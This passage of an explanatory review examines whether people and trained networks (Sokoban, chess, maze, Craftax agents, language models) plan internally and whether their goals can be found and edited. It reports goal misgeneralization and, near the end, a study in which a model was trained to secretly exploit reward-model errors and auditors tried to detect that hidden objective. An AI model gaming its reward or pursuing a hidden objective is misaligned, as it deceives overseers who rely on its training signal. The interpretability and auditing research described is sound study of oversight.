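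How people choose also depends on what they know and whether planning is worth the effort. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*, found that whether people plan depends most on knowing explicitly how the task works. But simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* indicate that planning doesn't improve performance in the original task, so people who didn't plan did no worse. People can also know the structure without using it to choose. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants could save time by moving the cursor early to where they expected the next symbol, and these movements showed that they knew the structure even though their choices didn't reflect it.

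Even a perfect model-based score would not show when the person did the planning. Somebody might work out right after winning, or while resting, that B is now better, and then remember this at the next choice without needing to search.

### How far people look ahead

The oldest way to study planning in people is to ask them to describe it. Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver to imitate students. They had the students describe their thinking, then compared the transcripts with the program's steps. Such transcripts can show people setting subgoals and rejecting approaches, which choices alone can't reveal. However, people can only report thoughts they notice and can put into words, and describing a thought may change it.

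In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred how people plan from their moves in a board game. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to check. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computer model to each player. The model uses a heuristic to score positions by features such as three pieces in a row, and it searches the most promising continuations. It also ignores unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

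For 40 people playing each other, the model correctly predicted about 41% of moves that had not been used to fit it. Versions without search predicted people's choices less well. The model also partly predicted how long people took to move and, in a separate experiment with ten players, where they looked on the board. Because the model was fitted only to moves, its predictions of timing and gaze are fairly strong evidence that people search when they play.

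Thirty people then practised over five sessions. They improved by 90 Elo points on average, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' heuristic got slightly worse. Planning depth also grew with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version, though their heuristics improved too.

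The fitted models looked four to six moves ahead, which is more than people usually report. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean people have an equally definite plan for each of those moves. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and it plans later moves only loosely. Players given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 planned more deeply but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more features.

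People seem to search much less in a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. The games varied in board size, the number of pieces placed per turn and the rules for winning. In one experiment, 302 people played some of the games against each other, once per game.

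A simple model described most of the players' moves best. It searches one move ahead and gives higher scores to moves that bring the player's own goal closer or block the opponent's. It was the main component in a statistical mixture of models for 37 of the 41 games, while a model that searched about five moves ahead usually fitted worse. Before playing, people could also estimate from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. The same model accounted for nearly all the consistent variation in these estimates.

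This is the best evidence here for Wentworth's claim that a search can generate heuristics for new goals. The players had no practice with the new winning conditions, but could work out from the rules what counted as progress. The simple model did less well on some unusual games, especially those where completing a line means losing, so people may need a different method when a goal reverses the usual one. All the games involved placing pieces on a grid, so they were new examples of a familiar kind of game.

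Experts depend much more on knowledge that applies only to their field. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes a theory that chess experts remember typical arrangements of pieces together with the moves that usually suit them. This helps explain why expertise generally transfers poorly between unrelated fields. Psychologists still disagree about whether expertise depends more on such memories or on looking ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the four-in-a-row experiments as an important contribution to that debate.

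### How people represent goals

Retargeting a person would require knowing what form the person's goals take. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) start from two properties of goals: they guide behaviour towards whatever would achieve them, and they can combine with each other and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will train, but increase the distance gradually. If they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they can add it to their routine without acquiring a new goal.

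Combining goals works better than combining behaviours. Suppose a rat knows one route to a large piece of cheese that passes a small blue piece, and another that passes a small pink piece. Averaging the routes might take the rat straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. The ability to do this is evidence that a system stores goals separately from the routines that serve them.

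Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between *syntax*, the form of an expression, and *semantics*, its meaning. Two goals, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more", can differ in form but call for nearly the same behaviour. The second may be easier to plan with, because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of many restaurants to avoid. Behaviour alone may not reveal which goal a person is using.

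The form also limits which goals a system can have. In reinforcement learning, a goal is usually a reward function that gives points for what is happening now, regardless of what happened earlier. Abel and Ho describe a proof that functions of this kind can't express every preference about how to behave. Suppose somebody wants one coffee and one tea each day, in either order. Let c and t be the points for coffee and tea in the afternoon. Coffee followed by tea must score higher than two coffees, so t > c. But tea followed by coffee must score higher than two teas, so c > t, and no choice of points satisfies both.

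A short program could handle this goal by storing the morning's drink and awarding a point if the afternoon's is different. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2025 work Abel and Ho discuss, represent human goals as programs that produce rewards. Such programs can refer to the order of events and include smaller goals as parts, so they are a natural way to describe the games and challenges people invent. But even if a program describes a goal well, the brain need not store the goal in that form. If it did, changing the goal could mean rewriting several connected instructions rather than replacing one destination.

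Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether people's goals are separate from how they represent the world. Suppose there are six ways to walk to a park. Someone who only wants to reach the park has no need to distinguish between them. If the person also wants coffee, the routes divide into those that pass a café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call these groups of goal-equivalent experiences *telic states*, and argue that goals determine which differences people represent.

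In the theory, the goal produces the grouping, so a new goal could automatically produce a new grouping rather than leave the person with a picture of the world made for the old goal. This depends on whether the brain still has the necessary details, such as where the cafés are. Amir and colleagues also propose that people choose goals partly by whether they can act on them. For example, a chess player in the opening may aim to control the centre because checkmate is too far away to plan for. The theory fits some findings about the brain, but Amir and colleagues call their predictions about the brain speculative.

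### Whether a person has one replaceable target

People usually accept an instruction for a reason of their own, such as earning money or helping a friend. The instruction gives them a subgoal and leaves that reason in place. In the board-game experiments, for example, players could offer a draw, and their opponents rejected 59 of the 142 offers. People were somewhat more willing to keep playing when a game seemed fun, even if they expected to gain slightly less by continuing. Their wish to enjoy themselves still affected their choices after they had accepted the goal of winning.

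Wentworth's best argument is that people can already plan toward goals supplied from outside. Participants choose sensible moves immediately after reading a new winning condition, and they change their behaviour when they read a message saying that gold now costs money. It would be strange if the same planning ability could work with thousands of temporary goals but not a permanent one. His argument doesn't require ordinary people to have a single ultimate goal instead of a mixture of changing motives, because he expects the edited person to be unlike them.

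Shah can reply that these experiments redirect only one activity at a time. Something else in the person determines whether they take part, how hard they try and when they stop, and nobody has shown that it is a single goal. It might be a collection of drives, habits and social pressures that compete for control of the search. In that case, hunger, boredom and fear could still interrupt the search after it was fixed on one target. Preventing this would require editing those as well, which is a much larger job than retargeting a search.

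Even if an edit successfully changed the person's target, it wouldn't give them the skills to reach it. If the new target required unfamiliar work, they would probably start by looking about one step ahead, like the first-time players, and would need practice to plan more deeply.

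## Experiments that look for search inside trained networks

People can describe their plans, and a programmer can point to the code that runs a search. With a trained network, researchers have only its behaviour and millions of numbers to go on. They therefore look for signs of search, but something simpler could produce each of these signs:

| Sign | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| The network does better with more time | It may only need the time to spread information through its memory or tidy up a first guess |
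| A probe can read later moves from the network's activity | The probe may be working out the moves itself, or the network may have memorized them |
| Changing those stored moves changes what the network does | A memorized route would control behaviour in the same way |
| The network considers an option and drops it | Later layers may only be correcting a poor guess |
| The network has a model of what its actions do | It may use the model for something other than choosing actions |
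| The network solves larger problems than it trained on | A simple local rule can also scale, such as keeping one hand on the wall of a maze |
| The network responds correctly to a new goal | It may have learned a separate routine for each goal |

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Finding a readable plan this way isn't enough to show that the network searches. The painted road signs don't search, even though anyone can read the whole route from them before the driver sets off, and repainting one sends the driver somewhere else. The evidence is stronger when several of the indicators in the table appear in the same network, as they do in one that plays Sokoban.

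### Why researchers suspected a Sokoban network of planning

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on randomly generated levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the networks received rewards but not the game's rules or any planning code.

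Their best all-round network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. Before every move it runs the three layers three times, which makes nine calculations in sequence. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier work.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels, while two networks with planning-like structures built in solved 84% and 57%. When Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the levels in a harder set. It also performed almost as well on levels with seven boxes as on levels with four.

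These results made planning plausible, but a large network with no memory between moves also solved 96% of the levels. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The 2019 definition of an optimizer would exclude it if the imitation involved no search, so applying that definition requires examining the network's internals.

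### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network and tested whether it forms plans, whether it evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and whether the plans influence its actions.

To find plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The simplest probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. They did far better than baseline probes given the board itself, so their success did not come entirely from the probes' own computation. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline probes a lot but made little difference to the probes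 trained on the network. This suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

For the second part of the test, Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows and tracked how they changed. The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, on several routes at once. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first and a longer one then replaced it. The arrows also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps. The examples of rejected routes suggest search, but they are hand-picked, and a network correcting a bad guess could produce much the same arrows.

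The third part was a causal intervention. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They then altered its memory so that it represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the network took the long walk and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, and made the long push in 56% to 81%. With random changes of similar size, it did so in about 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of cases, respectively.

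The levels in this test were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried interventions on hard standard levels. They could change the direction of a push in 49% of cases on average. Some pushes would have made the level unsolvable, so they also counted how often at least one of the three other directions worked, which was 82% of cases. When they stopped interfering after imposing a poor plan, the network usually came up with a better one and followed it, which a network replaying a memorized route would not do.

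Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The network had apparently learned to use these extra steps to plan. Most of the circles come in the first few moves of a level, and making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. They also trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, and in these versions standing still replaced many of the circles.

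### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers classed 59 of these as *path channels*, which store future moves. If a box will go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the two squares where the downward pushes start, and a "right" channel is active on the next two. Some path channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others store later moves. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

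To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped a group of channels at every step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate test, they changed the activity in the box-movement channels to make the network choose another action, and this worked 86.3% of the time.

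The network extends its plan with *plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights applied at every square. Pushing a box right moves it one square right, and one kind of kernel copies activity in a "right" channel one square to the right, which extends a route forward from the box. Another kind copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from the target. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes usually continue straight where they can. The network was not given a model of what each push does, but together the kernels contain part of one.

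Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity in the path channels. The same kernels carry this activity back along the route, which removes a dead end one square at a time. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction and ran into a wall. The negative activity spread back, the part of the route past the junction faded, and the correct branch appeared. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through it. Blocking the cause of the rejection stopped it, which is much better evidence that the network rejects options than watching arrows change.

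If two routes for a box remain, the network chooses between them with a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon shuts off the other. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with two equally good routes, where both stayed active after they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

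They found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern, an important part of the search, formed quite suddenly but within the first 1% of training, between about 10 and 19 million steps into a run of 2 billion. This is relevant to the argument that gradient descent may struggle to find search because many of the parts must be in place before any of them helps.

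The mechanism also explains why the network does poorly on larger boards. It was trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, and on much larger ones the activity fades before a long route is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by a constant, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. They also had to replace the network's last stage, which works only on the original board size, with a probe that chooses the next move. The planning machinery can therefore work on boards much larger than those it was trained on, but only with these changes.

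### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They cite as evidence its planning process and what they regard as a learned value function in the path channels.

There is strong evidence that the network searches, since it holds competing routes, drops those that fail, and selects one of the others. In 2024, however, Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that it does not. They defined search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They used a probe to look for the value of each plan and didn't find it. A probe could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably just by counting the squares the player was going to step on. The thinking time a level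 needed also didn't match the number of positions that A\* had to expand.

The later findings help explain why the probe failed. The network doesn't seem to store a score for each complete plan. It compares directions square by square, and the strength of the activity determines which one is kept. This is an unusual way to evaluate plans, but it still selects among them.

The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, so the path channels carry information about which moves are good. But training also penalized each step by 0.1 points, and the activity doesn't record the length of a route. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because it is completed first. In a simplified example where a route starts with its two end squares filled and grows by one square at each end per round, a route of 7 squares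 is complete after three rounds and a route of 13 after six.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation with two routes of these lengths. They started the network with both routes drawn except for two squares each. It chose the longer route, which happened to reach the target with stronger activity. When they left out three squares from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter one.

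An observer who only watched the network play would probably infer that finishing quickly is one of its goals. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is part of the network's behavioural objective, but the search does not represent it as a criterion. The preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search, so there is no stored penalty for length that somebody could increase or remove. Whether the network fully meets the 2019 definition depends on how literally one takes "explicitly represented". The network can reasonably be said to represent the objective of getting boxes to targets, but not the objective of doing so in few steps.

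The network can also respond to some changes in its goal. If a target moves to another square, the backward search starts from the new square and the network plans a different route, much as the route planner would if its destination changed from D to E. Changing the kind of goal, for example to keeping every box off the targets or lining the boxes up along a wall, is different, because the network's weights would still start a backward route wherever a target appears. None of these experiments gave the network a new kind of goal, though other researchers have tried to change what a network pursues.

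In this respect the network resembles the first of Shah's two architectures, a search built around one goal with heuristics suited to it. Parts of the network might be useful for other tasks, since the kernels encode how pushed boxes move. But the explanation is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels and don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another.

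### Look-ahead in a chess network

Search in Sokoban fits Vendrov's prediction about randomly generated mazes, which Sokoban levels resemble in some ways. Chess is a harder test of his view, because a player can do well by recognizing familiar patterns.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They removed its tree search and kept only the network that proposes moves. This network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass, so it can't do more computation by running longer.

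Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity should contain information about the rook's move before it moves the knight.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*. They altered the board slightly so that a different move was best, then copied the network's activity at one square from a run on the altered board into a run on the original. Doing this in a late layer, at the square where the player's second move would land, typically made the correct first move less likely, by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, even the most influential other square in that layer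 had a much smaller effect on average.

They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. They set one number in it to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the correct move's odds at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

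These results are good evidence of look-ahead, and they show that a fixed number of layers doesn't rule it out. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose puzzles that should require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

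*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. A probe could still find some information about the seventh move (counting both players' moves), although its accuracy was low. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it compares them.

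The component that Jenner and colleagues identified, however, matters most in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect unless those squares were also squares of the player's own moves. A normal chess search depends heavily on what the opponent can do, so the network may use a narrower method that works in common tactical situations.

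Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to the activity in its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. It collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct solution and the final output did not, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

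The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers have a general preference for safe play. They changed the network's activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

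The network's preference for safety is probably a rule that works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same puzzles through the tree search that produces the network's training examples, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training would therefore have favoured these sacrifices if such positions had come up.

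This is a problem for anyone who wants to control a network by changing the target of its search. Even if they find the search and edit its target correctly, a learned preference in a later layer could still override the result. An experiment would have to show that the edit changes the network's behavior as well as the search's result.

### Regression inside a transformer

A network can also optimize internally without choosing any actions. Suppose a transformer receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict the number that goes with 3. It could fit a line y = wx to the pairs by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 and moving w against the slope of half the total squared error:

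w ← w − 0.1 × [1 × (w − 2) + 2 × (2w − 4)]

The first three steps give w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the correct answer, 6. Each step is a weighted sum over the examples. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input with an operation called attention, and a simple form of attention can calculate such a sum. Successive layers could therefore carry out successive steps.

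Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that transformers perform this kind of regression. Taufeeque and colleagues summarize the argument as being that this makes the transformers mesa-optimizers whose objective is the regression error, and add that this is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues likewise treat learning from examples in the input as quite different from look-ahead.

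The argument fits the 2019 definition fairly well if gradient descent counts as search, but not if the network uses the least-squares formula instead. In either case, the optimization is very narrow. New examples in the input give a new line, but the network still minimizes squared error. Making it minimize something else, such as the largest single error, would require changing the calculation in its layers.

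### Tasks where networks use heuristics instead

Experiments on other small networks have had mixed results. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and identified the algorithm it had learned. But Taufeeque and colleagues report that Knutson and colleagues (2024) argued that recurrent networks designed to use more computation on harder problems generalize poorly and don't implement correct algorithms.

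Sandmann and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, even though exact methods for arithmetic are short and work for numbers of any size. A network therefore may not have learned an algorithm even when its task seems to call for one.

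## Experiments that try to find and change a network's goal

The most direct test of whether someone can retarget a network is to edit its goal and watch what it does. Suppose developers edit a network that delivers parcels to the clinic, hoping that it will deliver them to the library instead. A convincing demonstration would meet four requirements:

1. The network heads for the library. It isn't enough if it only stops going to the clinic.
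2. It delivers to the library about as well as it used to deliver to the clinic.
3. It still finds the library from unfamiliar starting points, or after somebody closes a corridor. A network that had only learned a new series of turns would fail this test.
4. The same method works for any destination, including places where the network never made deliveries in training.

Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's internal search requires all of these. An edit can also redirect a network without changing its goal. If the edit makes the robot mistake the library for the clinic, the robot will go to the library, but its goal is still to reach the clinic, and it may turn around when it notices the mistake. Some of the experiments below may have changed a network's beliefs about its surroundings rather than its goal.

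### A maze network that learned the wrong goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network often ignored it and went towards the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is another example.

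The maze network didn't always make this mistake, and reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. A statistical model given only three distances in each maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps, so nearby cheese seems to attract the network even when the route to it is long. A planner that only minimized steps would not be influenced by straight-line distance.

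About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through these and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They copied the activity of these 11 channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also affect the network in other ways.

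Next, they set one number in one channel to a large positive value, leaving the other 32,767 numbers in that layer unchanged. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the steps of the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The score is a per-step average, so a network that scores 0.7 on a ten-step route has only about a 3% chance of following the whole route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

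The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and Mini and colleagues could not send the network to every square. The network still tended to head for the corner. It is also unclear whether the edits changed its goal, because the edited network may still have been trying to reach the cheese but with the wrong location for it. In another test, they recorded the difference that the cheese makes to the network's activity and subtracted it. The network then sought the cheese much less, often behaving as if there were none in the maze. Adding the same difference did not make it seek the cheese more, although one might expect it to if the difference controlled how strongly the network pursued cheese.

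The distinction between moving the cheese and changing the goal matters little in practice if the only goals that matter are places in a maze. It would matter if developers wanted the network to do something else, such as explore every corridor, and nothing in this experiment suggests how to make it do that.

### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

The Sokoban network plans, but Bush, who helped study it, considers retargeting infeasible in that game. In the undated post *Searching for Goals*, Bush therefore tested Wentworth's proposal on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. Bush hoped a game with so many useful subgoals would encourage an agent to learn long-range reasoning that could be aimed at any of them.

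The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps by model-free reinforcement learning. Bush first looked for a goal in its internal activity using linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The probes were good at predicting which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing, but probes that saw only the agent's observation of the game did just as well. Bush also tried to steer the agent by changing its activity along the directions the probes had found, but this didn't make it pursue other goals.

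Bush concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. The comparison between probes is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as Bush notes, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. The observation probes were therefore so accurate that the others couldn't have done much better, even if the agent did store its goal. Testing situations in which two goals made equal sense would be more informative. The failed steering is better evidence, but it only rules out goals stored in the simple form that these probes can find.

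The second approach was to change the agent's weights:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. Additional training of this kind is called *fine-tuning*.
2. Find the weights that changed the most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent.
4. Measure how much of the new reward the original agent now earns, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

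Copying 500 to 50,000 of the fine-tuned agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent made it do as well on the new task as the fine-tuned one. Different sets of copied weights made it kill cows, craft torches or build bridges across water.

This meets the first two requirements, since the agent pursues something new and is good at it. But a cow-hunting graft could work in two ways. The new weights might give a planner the target "cow" and leave it to work out how to find one. Or they might strengthen an existing reflex to attack cows on sight. Bush calls the results inconclusive but thinks the reflex is more likely. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do in ordinary Craftax, so strengthening old habits could be enough.

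Bush also found that the agent seems to have separate sets of weights for particular goals, with no shared set that could be aimed at any goal. At least for an agent of this size, this counts against Wentworth's recursion argument, under which a single routine should accept many targets. Overall, Bush interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range reasoning.

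The grafts also give developers less control than they might seem to, because Bush had to train an agent on a new goal before finding the weights for it. Retargeting is supposed to make that training unnecessary. Bush suggests this might matter less for agents based on language models, because their training text covers almost any goal people might want to give them. That is a reasonable hope, but a model that has learned about a goal doesn't necessarily have a set of weights that pursues it.

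### Agents designed to compare places with a goal

It is easier to redirect an agent whose designers decided how it would represent its goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied a method that trains an agent to reach a single goal without giving it any rewards. The agent learns to represent each state s as a list of numbers, ψ(s), scaled to have length 1. The similarity between a state and the goal g is

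ψ(s) · ψ(g)

which is 1 if the two lists are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how training aligns these lists, the agent acts as if this similarity were its reward. States that it visits without finding the goal gradually become less similar to the goal, so it goes on to explore elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the states on the successful route become more similar to it.

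They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms. When they gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent visited the room containing the patch much more, and often detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. They then gave every state in one room the opposite representation, −ψ(g). The agent avoided that room during and after learning, and found other ways to the goal.

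The agent stayed competent and found new routes, a better result than the maze network's. However, the researchers knew where to make the change because the training method defines the similarity that the agent maximizes. They also changed which places resembled the goal, not the goal itself, and in the avoidance test the agent learned with the change already in place. The result is good evidence that an agent can be easy to redirect if it compares states with a stored goal, but it doesn't show that a network would learn to work this way without being designed to.

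### Goals inside language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, and from completely open to maze-like. They compared the model's moves with the best moves, as computed by the A\* search algorithm.

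The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the subgoal of fetching the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

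They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 76% of the squares in 11-by-11 grids, while a linear probe identified only 39%. A linear probe can therefore miss information that is there, which is a reason to be careful with Bush's result. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

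On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the blurry reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues see this as a sign that the model was often pursuing the goal but was wrong about where things were. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because in an open grid two of the four directions are often equally good, so some moves would match a wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

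Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The probe got five moves in a row right at most 7% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning, though random guessing would get only 0.1%. The goal's position was also harder to decode after the model had finished reasoning. Anyone editing the goal would therefore have to choose when to edit as well as where.

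Arghal and colleagues found it easier to read the goal than to change it. In preliminary tests, they used activation patching to copy in activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was on another square. This affected the model's choice of move only if they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect on the move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid comes close to showing it a different grid, so that result doesn't identify a separate goal that someone could swap.

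A simpler task shows that editing information readable from a network's activity may not change its behavior. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small language-model agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. In four of the five model families they tested, the agent's internal activity correctly represented the request as clear, but changing that representation had no effect on whether the agent asked. Pushing the activity along a different direction turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while pushing it along random directions almost never did.

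That is precise control over one narrow choice between asking and acting, but neither option is a goal that the agent plans for. Making the change permanent was also hard. Zavattari and colleagues retrained only the layers that seemed responsible, and this worked reliably in one of the five families. They twice wrote down a rule to predict where it would work, and both rules failed on new models.

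In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are systems that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three worked out the objective using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This is encouraging for the first step of Wentworth's plan, which is to find out what a system is aiming at. But the teams only had to describe the objective, which is easier than finding the part of the network that holds it, and they didn't try to replace it.

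### A robot that reaches for the wrong block

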